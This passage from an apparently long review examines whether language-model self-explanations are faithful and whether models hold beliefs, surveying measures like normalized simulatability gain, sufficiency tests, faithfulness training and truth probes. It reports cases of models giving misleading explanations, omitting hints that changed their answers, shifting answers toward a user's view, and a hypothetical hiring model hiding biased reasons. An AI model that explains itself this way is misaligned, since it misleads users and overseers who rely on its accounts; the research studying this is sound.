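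They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of questions, and averaged the results over five predictors. On average, every model's explanations helped, with an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%, or a rise in accuracy of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. But the results varied a lot. NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and dataset the explanations made no clear difference or made the predictions worse.

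Part of the shortfall comes from models answering the same question differently on different runs, since no explanation can make a random answer predictable. To measure this part, the researchers calculated the score of an ideal predictor that always names a model's most frequent answer. For Qwen3-32B, this predictor would score 77.8%, while the model's explanations scored 35.6%, so most of the shortfall has some other cause.

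Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation. For example, GPT-5.2 considered a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. It chose to go straight, explaining that since the numbers were equal it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

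Cases like this one answer Gerard Sans's complaint that calling one chain of thought unfaithful predicts little about other contexts. On the predictive view, calling GPT-5.2's explanation unfaithful means that it gives a wrong idea of what the model does in a similar case, so the verdict is already about other inputs. Sans is still right about distant contexts, because a score from pairs of similar patients doesn't show how faithful the model's explanations of the code it writes would be.

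### Explanations swapped between models

A sensible explanation might help a predictor no matter which model wrote it. An experiment using NSG tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. Averaged by family, the models' own explanations scored between 30.2% and 35.9%, and the substitutes between 28.0% and 33.2%. Every family scored higher with its own explanations, by 1.7 points for Gemma 3 up to 4.3 points for GPT-5.

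*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* stresses this advantage, which it attributes to privileged self-knowledge. But given the advantage's size, roughly nine-tenths of the benefit did not depend on the model explaining itself. Any capable model asked to justify a diagnosis of heart disease will probably mention the chest pain and the patient's age, and most models probably use them. Someone who holds the predictive view can accept this, since another model's explanation of a decision can be as useful as the model's own. Only the remaining tenth or so of the benefit is relevant to whether a model reports on itself.

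In their summary of the work, Mayne and colleagues suggest that even those points may come either from models introspecting on their reasoning or simply from facts the models learned about themselves during training. A person can similarly know that she is usually late without observing what makes her late on a given morning.

The predictors in this experiment were language models, which can distort the results. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the output of classifiers that, for example, sort short biographies by occupation. They chose test items so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. A predictor that classified every item correctly would therefore score 50%. Yet on several datasets the predictors scored above 70% when given only the task description and category names. They evidently guessed many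 of the classifier's mistakes from their own knowledge of the task, and explanations changed their guesses little.

Replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_0" blocked this shortcut, but the best-scoring explanation then only revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon" and contained no information about how the classifier decides. NSG is less exposed to both problems because it subtracts how well the predictor does without the explanation and doesn't hide what the answers mean. But the experiment shows that an explanation can improve prediction for reasons unrelated to the decision.

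Other kinds of test also provide some evidence. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used both people and models as predictors and also got positive results. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the test from yes-or-no questions to longer texts. Explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news, but were much less helpful for predicting its medical suggestions.

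### Whether an explanation is sufficient

NSG measures what an explanation adds to the question and the answer. A more demanding test is whether the explanation alone contains enough information to account for the answer. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) calls such an explanation sufficient. Researchers can test a heat map for sufficiency by keeping the highlighted parts of the input, varying the rest and checking whether the output stays the same. The paper extends the idea to explanations in ordinary language by considering all the other inputs that could have received the same explanation.

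They prove that, if the model's output is not constant across those inputs, the explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another. Suppose a model approves visa applications from everyone with a job offer except people with a criminal record. It approves one application and explains that the applicant has a job offer. If no applicant has a record, the model approves everyone who fits the explanation, so the explanation is sufficient. If a third of the applicants with job offers have records, the model refuses a third of those who fit the explanation, so the same explanation is insufficient. A claim that an explanation is sufficient is incomplete until it specifies the inputs. The choice of inputs affects NSG in the same way, since a predictor who relied on the visa explanation would do well with the first group and badly with the second.

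Nguyen and her co-authors use the model itself to choose the inputs, as they explain in a presentation of the work. The model answers a question and explains its answer. It then reads the explanation, writes alternative inputs that would fit it, and answers those. The researchers compare the new answers with the original one and call the resulting score self-consistent sufficiency, or SCSuff. The explanations were generally insufficient, even though letting the model choose the inputs ought to favour it. Scores had little to do with the model's size or accuracy.

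This doesn't contradict the positive results for NSG. The visa explanation would help a predictor that had no information about which factors influenced the model, even though it leaves out the criminal record. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for models prompted to name the three factors that mattered most to their answers. The rankings partly agreed with the measured effects, but the three named factors were not reliably the three strongest.

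*What LLMs explain is not what they believe* uses "beliefs" to mean the range of inputs that a model generates when it reads its own explanation, though the title might suggest the model's beliefs about its reasons. These inputs may reveal what the model associates with the explanation, but nothing in the method shows that the model represents anything as true. An alternative title for the work, which begins *Sufficiency is Relative*, uses the more neutral phrase "model-induced input distributions". A critic who denies that models have beliefs can accept every result described in those terms.

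### Training models to explain themselves

If faithfulness shows up in behaviour, researchers can reward it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words into questions and checked whether the answer changed. In their example, a model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. It answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful, but switches to "to take credit" when the word "secretly" is inserted before "stayed late". They rewarded a model for mentioning the inserted word in its explanation if the word had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it had not. Training raised the correlation between a word's influence on the answer and the model's mention of it from near zero to as much as 0.664.

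Some models were trained only to say yes or no when asked whether inserted words had changed their answer. They became good at this, but their explanations still left out the influential words. So a model can learn to identify an influence without learning to disclose it, and leaving something out of an explanation doesn't show that the model lacks usable information about it.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) instead rewarded a model for chains of thought that let another model predict its answers. The trained model learned to state in its reasoning when it was following a planted hint. For example, when a user asked whether a woman had been wrong to eat her husband's last donut and said they thought she hadn't, the model wrote that the act was inconsiderate but that it would adjust its answer to the user's view. On one set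 of logic questions, the share of influential hints that the other model could detect from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with few false alarms.

The training worked much less well without planted hints. Hase and Potts report average gains across the main tests of about 35 points with hints and two points on more varied questions. On two of the four sets of varied questions, predictors without access to the reasoning improved as well, so even that gain came from the answers rather than the reasoning. Training on one kind of question did not carry over to the other, and it did not help much with hints against an answer, such as a note marking an option as incorrect.

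Other methods have generalised better. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, found the word in each input that most affected a model's prediction, and trained the model to name it. The model also became better at a different task, editing a sentence to flip its own prediction. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour, using thousands of experiments on naturally occurring behaviour such as the mistake about the parameter names. These models improved on new kinds of prompt. They also became better at judging whether removing a hint would change their answer, although their training had not used hints. Training models to write full explanations gave weaker and more mixed results.

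A mismatch between explanation and behaviour can also be addressed by changing the behaviour. Pres and colleagues asked a small Llama model to state its rules for handling different kinds of requests. One version of the training changed the stated rules to fit the model's behaviour, and NSG rose from −0.09 to 0.81. Another changed the behaviour to fit the rules. The model then produced harmful responses to 0.5% of attempts to elicit them, down from 15%, but NSG fell to −0.29. A jury made up of the same model had judged whether its behaviour fitted its rules, and the rules remained too vague for an outside predictor to use. Without safeguards, the models tended to adopt the rule "be safe" for every situation, which is easy to satisfy but gives a predictor almost no information about what the model will do.

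Changing a model's behaviour to match its explanations is an odd way to make them faithful. A man who claims that he never eats after eight, and then gives up late suppers to make it true, is no better at describing himself. People can now rely on his claim, but he has treated it as a resolution. A score for the match between statement and behaviour cannot distinguish better self-description from changed behaviour, so researchers who want a model to report on itself have to know whether training changed its statements or its behaviour.

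Successful training would show that a model's explanations can depend on what influences its answers. That would count against Sarkar's claim that language models cannot explain themselves, at least if describing those influences is enough to count as an explanation. It would not show that the model looks inward, because a model could learn which words tend to influence models like itself and apply that knowledge as an outsider would. Karvonen and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming introspection. Successful training also would not show that the model believes its explanation, since the rewards in these experiments depend only on what the model writes and how it answers.

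### Good predictions from a wrong account of the cause

The main objection to the predictive view is that an explanation can predict well and still misdescribe the cause. Suppose a model decides on loans by postcode but cites income in its explanations, in a city where rich people live in rich districts. When two applicants differ in both income and district, an observer who trusts the explanation will usually predict the right decision. To expose the error, researchers need rich applicants from poor districts or poor applicants from rich ones, and real data contain few of either. NSG's realistic pairs make it a better guide to ordinary behaviour, but they can also make it a weaker test of causes than experiments that change one thing at a time, such as those of Matton and her co-authors.

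Even well-chosen inputs can't always distinguish two procedures that give the same results. Someone who believes Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 will correctly predict that it adds 36 and 59 to get 95, and will be right about other sums too. Yet the researchers who traced the computation found no such step. Differences in procedure may still show up in a model's mistakes. A model that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit might sometimes be off by ten. But if two procedures gave the same outputs on every input, predicting outputs could not show which explanation was right.

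Parcalabescu and Frank would class all these tests as measures of self-consistency, and many of the researchers who use them claim no more. Cheah and colleagues call observable influence a proxy for a model's internal computation. Doi and colleagues call their training examples "pseudo-faithful" because they have no truly faithful explanations to train on. Neither qualification would be needed if faithfulness were simply predictive value. The principle behind NSG is only that a faithful explanation should help an observer. This doesn't imply that every helpful explanation is faithful, although *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes a score of 1 as perfectly faithful.

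It is more reasonable to treat predictive value as evidence of faithfulness than as its definition. Predictive value is good evidence about what an answer depends on, especially when the test inputs separate the possible influences, but poor evidence about how the model gets from those influences to the answer. Using it as evidence still doesn't require the model to have beliefs. The GPT-5.2 explanation would mislead people even if a critic called the property "usefulness" and reserved "faithfulness" for systems that have beliefs.

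Accurate information about a model can also fail to improve predictions. Karvonen and colleagues gave predictors three tools for reading a model's internal activations, and none improved accuracy over reading the conversation alone. The tools usually detected both the feature that an edit would change and the behaviour in question, but their output almost never showed that one caused the other. Even an entirely correct explanation will score zero if the predictor would have guessed everything in it anyway.

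Predictive value therefore depends partly on what the listener already knows. A doctor who knows that a model weighs age heavily learns little when the model cites a patient's age, while the patient may learn a great deal. The definition of a good explanation in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs* (Mahon, Ford and Hackett, 2026) similarly takes account of how strongly the listener already believes each fact that the explanation could cite. A good explanation in this sense requires a listener with beliefs, but this leaves open whether the explainer must have any.

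## The case that language models have beliefs, or something close enough

Someone can accept that only something with beliefs can explain itself faithfully but reject premise 4 of the argument from belief, that language models lack what belief requires. If models do have beliefs, their explanations can be faithful or unfaithful even by the critics' standard.

One argument that language models have beliefs is that they know things, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and whatever knows something believes it. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, find this argument too simple. A model might carry information about Paris without knowing anything about it, just as a walker can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, though the snow knows nothing about wildlife.

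Cappelen and Dever offer another direct argument, summarised in Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). People reliably recognise when someone answers a question, and they naturally say that models answer questions too. Only something with beliefs and intentions can answer a question, so Cappelen and Dever conclude that models have both. A critic will reply that saying models "answer" is only a figure of speech. Going further requires an account of what belief is.

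### Representations and dispositions to act

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) tests models against existing theories of belief. Nearly all of these theories explain belief in terms of internal representations, dispositions to act, or both. The paper finds strong evidence that models have the representations but leaves open whether they have the dispositions.

Depending on the theory, a representation has to carry information about the world, help to cause behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what it represents, or result from a process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that models meet all five conditions. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Probes that read its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate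 of 1.7%.

This doesn't yet show that the model represents the board, because a probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from that list. The 2024 version of the paper describes how to test this by editing the activations that seem to encode a square and checking whether the model's moves change accordingly. Millière and Buckner report that the moves do change, although later research suggests that the model relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules instead of one consistent picture of the board.

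Some critics object that a model trained on text has had no contact with the things it writes about. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause people to write about cats, and that this writing shapes the model. They add that a state can represent something that neither causes it nor results from it. For example, a barometer reading represents a coming storm because a drop in air pressure causes both.

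The philosopher Grace Helton argues that people believe something only if they ought to give it up when they meet strong counterevidence, and that nobody ought to do what they can't do. A model's parameters stay fixed during a conversation, so it may seem unable to give anything up, and so unable to believe anything. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that models adapt to information in a prompt. On this view, a model could have short-lived beliefs in its activations, like those of the man with amnesia, even if nothing stored in its parameters counts as a belief.

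Dispositions to act matter most under interpretationism, Davidson and Dennett's view that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. Its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. Coding agents seem to fit this description. They break a task into steps, edit files, run tests and try again when something fails. If an agent says it rewrote a function because a test was failing, it seems to cite a belief about the code, much as the driver who left the motorway cited a belief about the road.

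Goldstein and Levinstein have reservations even here. Users set an agent's goals, each session starts afresh, and the agent's training and instructions may conflict. They think instability may be the most serious threat, since a slightly different prompt can produce very different behaviour. One possible reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Another is that the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and often says things it doesn't believe.

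A model that says things it doesn't believe would meet the condition for an unfaithful explanation set by the critics' first premise. But this reply needs independent evidence of what the model believes, because without it anyone could explain away any inconsistency, however large, as a lie.

### Whether a model's states answer to truth

Belief requires more than representing the world, because people also represent things they only imagine. A man who imagines that he is head chef at a French restaurant makes no mistake if he isn't, but if he believes it, his belief is defective, even if it gives him confidence in the kitchen. Philosophers express this by saying that truth is the norm of belief.

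Hofweber and colleagues, who take the example from imagining, use this norm to argue against beliefs in models. Pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, adjusts a model until its probabilities for the next token match the training text. Its internal states are therefore supposed to help predict text, which they can do well or badly whether or not they are true. If a model predicts writing about the weather best by using a simple but false picture of the atmosphere, the picture does everything it is supposed to do, so its falsity is no defect, and it is not a belief. The argument applies even to a model whose picture happens to be true, because the picture would still be there only to predict text, so having a world model is not enough for having beliefs.

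Hernandez Flowerman argues for a similar conclusion, that the structure of language models makes them incapable of belief. The argument is meant to work both for philosophers who think that belief has a norm only in a trivial or conceptual sense and for those who think the norm has real force. Philosophers who deny that belief has any norm can ignore it.

Hofweber and colleagues largely accept it for models that have had only pre-training. But companies train their assistants further, often by rewarding answers that people rate highly. If the raters favor truthful answers, the training selects internal states partly because they help to produce such answers, so tracking the truth can become part of those states' function. Hofweber and colleagues think that a camera, or training text chosen for its truth, could have the same effect. Millière and Buckner describe a related argument by Mollo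 and Millière that rewards for factual accuracy can give a model's states the function of representing the world.

Raters can reward only what they believe to be true, so the link to truth is indirect. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that human perception raises a similar problem, because perception may connect people only with how things appear. Training on problems with checkable answers, such as arithmetic, does not rely on raters' opinions.

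A comparison with evolution also raises a problem for the norm-of-truth argument. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, note that evolution selected people for reproductive fitness, yet people track the truth in at least some domains. Defenders of the argument can accept this, since it shows only that a system can track truth as a means to something else. But if the process that produced a state determines what counts as a defect in it, a false human belief that helped its holder reproduce would not be defective. Defenders therefore need another source for the norm on human beliefs, and a reason why models can't share it.

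Rewards for truthfulness may not extend to what a model says about itself. A rater can look up the capital of France but can't see why the model gave its answer, so may reward an explanation that is merely plausible. The argument from belief requires only that the explainer have beliefs to act on, such as the driver's belief about the jam, so this problem doesn't save it. But a model could have such beliefs without having any about which of them led to its answer.

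### Coherence and strength of belief

Hofweber and colleagues distinguish between being irrational and being arational, which closely parallels the distinction between "always unfaithful" and "neither faithful nor unfaithful". A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she violates a norm that applies to her, while a toaster is arational because no such norm applies to it. On their view, models with only pre-training are generally like the toaster, because internet text is full of contradictions and a model that is supposed to predict it has no reason to be consistent. Models fine-tuned for truthfulness are more like the person, since contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

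Beliefs also vary in strength. Hofweber and colleagues propose to read a model's credence, or degree of belief, in a proposition p from its token probabilities:

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

Here as(p) is the total probability the model gives to ways of assenting, such as "yes" or "sure", when the prompt is "Is it the case that p?", and ds(p) is the total for ways of dissenting. If a model gives 0.60 to assent, 0.15 to dissent and 0.25 to evasive replies, its credence in p is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. The formula leaves out evasive replies because a refusal to discuss a topic needn't indicate doubt.

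By the laws of probability, the credences in p and in its negation should add up to 1. Suppose that the same method gives the model a credence of 0.35 in not-p, so that the total is 1.15. An argument by the philosopher James Joyce shows what is wrong with this. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by adding up the squared distances between credences and the truth, which counts as 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one:

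| Credences in p and not-p (invented) | Brier score if p is true | Brier score if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.35 | 0.1625 | 1.0625 |
| 0.725 and 0.275 | 0.15125 | 1.05125 |

The second pair adds up to 1 and is closer to the truth however things turn out. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth in every possible case. Anything that aims at truth therefore has reason to be coherent, and Hofweber and colleagues conclude that this applies to suitably fine-tuned models as much as to people.

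The formula can't show that models have beliefs, because it measures credence only if there are beliefs to measure. Keeling and Street, whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, object that nothing justifies inferring a model's confidence in a proposition from the probability it assigns to a token. A model might favour "yes" simply because people often answer that kind of question with "yes".

Hofweber and colleagues also say that their method covers only "revealed belief" and would fail for a model that lies. This seriously limits its use for explanations. If a model leaves a hint out of its explanation but says "yes" when asked whether the hint affected its answer, the two statements conflict, and the method can't establish that either of them expresses what the model really believes.

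Hofweber and colleagues are also more cautious than Goldstein and Levinstein about whether models respond to evidence. They find it unclear what would count as evidence for a language model, and conclude that norms for revising beliefs don't yet apply to many models. Anyone who accepts premise 3, which requires a believer to compare expectations with what happens, will doubt that such models have beliefs. But Hofweber and colleagues were writing in 2024 and were thinking of models without perception. An agent that runs a program and reads the error message has something much more like evidence.

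### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert is someone who tends to act and react in certain ways, whatever in her brain causes this. Similarly, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, to avoid buying them, and to think less of a friend's taste if he wears them. An alien with these dispositions would share the belief, even if its insides were completely unlike ours.

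The dispositions Schwitzgebel has in mind include conscious experiences, such as revulsion at the dungarees or surprise at learning that they are fashionable. A system with no consciousness would therefore be at best an in-between case of a believer. Since he expects no agreement soon about whether AI systems are conscious, he introduces the term "belief*" for a state that requires only the right behaviour and the right transitions between states. A language model has the belief* that P if:

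- it consistently says P when asked about P;
- it often says P when P is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies P or what obviously follows from P, or professes ignorance about them;
- it commonly draws straightforward conclusions from P and its other beliefs* when they matter to what it is about to write;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless it meets new evidence against P.

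In March 2025, Schwitzgebel judged that models generally did not meet these conditions. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron, giving its atomic number as 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27 and changed its answer to cobalt. He thought that models did much better on common knowledge, such as the capital of France, and that this was probably enough for belief*. Newer models have long surpassed the ones in his examples of failure, so his conditions are more useful today than his verdict.

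Belief* also allows for a version of the coin in the pocket example. Schwitzgebel imagines a nursing robot that leaves some pills in a drawer, later finds the drawer empty, and asks whether somebody has moved them. The robot has acted on an expectation and responded when it turned out to be wrong, whether or not it felt anything. A critic could insist that real surprise has to be felt, but premise 4 would then depend on whether models are conscious, which is even harder to settle than whether they have world models.

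On this account, a model that says it rejected an applicant for lack of experience must have the matching dispositions, such as rejecting similar applicants and drawing the right conclusions about new ones. This standard is close to the predictive view of faithfulness and has a similar weakness. A driver may believe there is a jam ahead, and have all the dispositions that go with this belief, but leave the motorway only because she needs petrol. If she gives the jam as her reason, she is reporting a belief she really has, but it played no part in her decision.

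### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the model. Researchers can measure a person's beliefs by offering her bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. On the other hand, researchers with access to a model can read and edit all its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest looking for a state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses when it decides what to write. They call such a state belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions:

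| Condition | Requirement | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs | It marks "Paris is in France" as false |
| Coherence | Its verdicts fit together across negations, rewordings and combinations of sentences | It marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true |
| Uniformity | One method of reading the state works across different subjects | The method works for cities but not for numbers |
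| Use | The model relies on the state to produce its output | Editing the state makes no difference to what the model writes |

A state can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to separate true sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" from false ones such as "Penguins can fly". The probes were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but the data contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences. The probes had evidently detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences rather than truth itself. The state they read met the accuracy condition, at least on those sentences, but failed the coherence condition.

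Coherence alone doesn't show that an internal state is a belief. Popular opinion in the West is also fairly coherent, so a state that tracked it could pass the test. Use is a stronger test, because researchers can change the state and see whether the model's answers get worse. But nobody knows the whole procedure by which a model turns its beliefs, if it has any, into text, and true beliefs don't always lead to true statements, since a liar needs them as much as an honest speaker does.

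Uniformity is partly a practical requirement, since researchers would have little use for a state they had to read differently for every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth differently for different subjects would have beliefs in some sense, though not a single belief-like representation. They also allow that models may have nothing that meets the conditions, in which case it probably wouldn't be very useful to say that models have beliefs.

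They want to measure beliefs partly to check explanations. They imagine a model that interviews job candidates and justifies its recommendations on respectable grounds, when race or gender actually influenced them. If researchers could read the model's beliefs, they could compare them with its stated reasons. But they would still have to establish that a given belief affected the recommendation. The model may correctly represent that a candidate has ten years' experience, and generally use such facts, without having used this one.

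### Whether behaviour has to come first

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that this search begins in the wrong place. They criticise the method of listing the typical features of belief, finding an internal state that has them, and concluding that the model has beliefs. Their main objection is that acceptance, a different kind of state, could pass the same test.

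A lawyer may accept her client's story for a trial without believing it. She reasons from it, keeps her other claims consistent with it and acts on it. But belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance depends on practical stakes. To find out whether she believes the story or only accepts it, one would have to see what she does outside court, or when more depends on whether the story is true. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to make this distinction. They add that some philosophers think people's beliefs are fragmented, so that different contexts bring out different ones, and a probe would struggle to detect such fragmentation too.

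They support their argument with a critique of neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues, who argue that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. Some fish produce weak electric fields to find their way and catch prey in the dark. Researchers first studied these fish by applying electrical signals to the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that such broad signals mostly serve communication and that prey produce narrower ones. Tests with narrow signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed.

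Friedman and Duede recommend observing language models' behaviour while varying the training and instructions, the prompt, the available tools and the earlier conversation. They think this can answer practical questions about trust and control without settling whether models have beliefs. Their argument therefore does not support premise 4, although it undermines one way of refuting it.

The acceptance objection shows that a probe in a single setting isn't enough, but not that behaviour has to come first. Researchers could vary the evidence or the stakes and see which of these the same internal state changes with. Friedman and Duede see a place for such tools, though they warn that designing the data would itself be a research task. Behaviour alone has limits too. When Claude said it had carried the 1, its answers were consistent with that, and only looking inside the network showed that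 it hadn't. Still, Goldstein and Levinstein favoured internal evidence partly because models offered so little behaviour to study, and this reason weakens as agents take on longer and more varied tasks.

Acceptance also raises a problem for the argument from belief. Suppose the driver doubts a radio report of a jam but treats it as good enough to act on. If she says she turned off because of the report, she explains herself faithfully, although she never believed there was a jam. So premise 2, that only something with beliefs can take a thing to be so and act on it, may be too strong. A critic can reply that she did believe there had been a report, and that only creatures with some beliefs can accept anything. This is plausible for people, but the critic needs an argument for it before using it to rule out models.

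### The network, the conversation or the character

Any beliefs would have to belong to something, and Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, returns to his distinction between the bare network and the conversational agent built around it. He thinks the agent's behaviour brings it somewhat closer to the sort of thing that can have beliefs, but he does not yet apply the word "belief" to a simple agent of this kind.

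*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) attributes beliefs to the authors whom a model imitates. In a small experiment, Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author. Type A believes one set of statements, type B believes another, and type O believes both sets, even where they contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small neural network to predict them, without labeling the articles by author type.

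Of the articles the network produced, 31% were consistent with type A, 33% with type B, and the remaining 36% only with type O. A simple probe could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for type A, the network produced type A statements 89% of the time. The network as a whole had no coherent view of the imaginary world, but it could represent an author who had one and write accordingly. Andreas concludes that, for a model trained on authors who disagree, beliefs exist "only for individual agents being modeled in context".

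He was writing about models trained only to predict text. Assistants now have further training that gives them a more consistent character, but they can still play others. Shanahan and co-authors have also proposed describing chatbots in terms of role play. Suppose a user asks an assistant to play a Victorian doctor, then asks why he bled a patient, and the doctor replies that she had too much blood. Whether this explanation is faithful depends on whose beliefs it has to match.

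If the beliefs belong to the network, the doctor's explanation is unfaithful. In most conversations the same network will describe bloodletting as harmful, and it wrote about excess blood because the user asked for a Victorian doctor.

If each conversation is a separate agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, a faithful explanation has to match what that agent took to be true, even if the next agent would disagree. This seems to be a problem for tests that change a question and run the model again. When Matton and colleagues swapped the genders of two candidates, the new answers would have come from new agents. But those agents had the same network as the original and almost the same prompt, so their answers are good evidence of what the original would have done.

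If the beliefs belong to the character, the doctor's explanation seems faithful. The danger is that every explanation could then be faithful. A novelist can give a character a motive just by writing it down. If a model's characters worked like this, the assistant that switched from D to C really would have chosen C for the reasons it gave, and the hint would have affected only the network behind it.

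The encyclopedia experiment suggests a stricter standard. The network represented the author's type before it wrote the later statements, and this representation helped determine them. Similarly, we could require a character's explanation to match states that the model formed before giving the explanation and that influenced the answer. A reason that first appeared in the explanation would not count. Even by this standard, an explanation could be accurate about the character and leave out the hint, if the hint changed the answer without affecting what the model represented the character as believing. The explanation would still be unfaithful on the process view, which doesn't depend on who holds the beliefs, because the hint helped produce the answer.

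## Evidence on whether models hold stable belief-like states

If a model's view of a question changed with every rewording, there would be little point in saying it had one. Researchers have tested how stable models' belief-like states are by reading the states from activations, inferring them from answers, arguing with the models, and training false facts into the models.

### How a truth probe works, and how early probes failed

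A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B). To build a truth probe, researchers feed the model statements that they have labelled true or false, record the numbers for the last token at one layer, and train a small classifier to recover the labels. The classifier never sees the words. In its simplest form it computes

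P(true) = σ(w · h)

where h is the list of numbers, measured from its average over the training statements, w is an equally long list of weights, and σ converts the result into a probability. Researchers call w a "truth direction".

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two early methods on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer Meta model. One was Azaria and Mitchell's method, which trains probes on labelled statements. These probes had failed the coherence condition on negated sentences, and the table shows how badly they failed on scientific facts.

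| Layer | Original statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after training on the originals and on other negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so a score of 37% is worse than chance. A probe that responded to familiar pairings, such as "earth" with "orbits the sun", would make this kind of mistake, because it would also label "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true.

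The other method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels. Burns and colleagues, who devised it, gave the probe pairs made up of a statement and its negation, and trained it to minimise

loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities it gives to the statement and the negation. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. But a probe that gave 0.97 to every sentence without a "not" and 0.03 to every sentence with one would have a loss of only 0.0009, though it would know nothing about truth. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did almost exactly this at the last layer, where the averages were 0.968 and 0.035. Their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and 50% is the lowest score possible with this method.

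Levinstein and Herrmann also doubted that even an accurate probe would reveal what a model believes. Suppose a man's uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The man can forecast prices well by reversing his uncle's predictions, but the resulting forecasts are not his uncle's beliefs. A probe might similarly extract accurate information that the model itself never uses in that way.

### What later probes found

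Levinstein and Herrmann attributed the probes' failure on negation to the probes themselves, but Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attributed it to the models. Using eight Llama models of increasing ability, they trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B but worked on four for Llama-3.1-8B and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

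Bao and colleagues used a lenient test. They scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random true statement above a random false one, and counted any score above 0.5, the score for guessing, as a success. As a control, they replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers. Probes for one topic then scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned rather than producing the distinction themselves.

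The choice of layer matters too. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on similar sentences from the fourth layer on. But between layers 4 and 10 it misclassified nearly all the negated sentences, and it handled both kinds only from the middle layers on. This can't fully explain the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found earlier, because they used layers near the end of their model. That model's lower capability seems a likelier cause.

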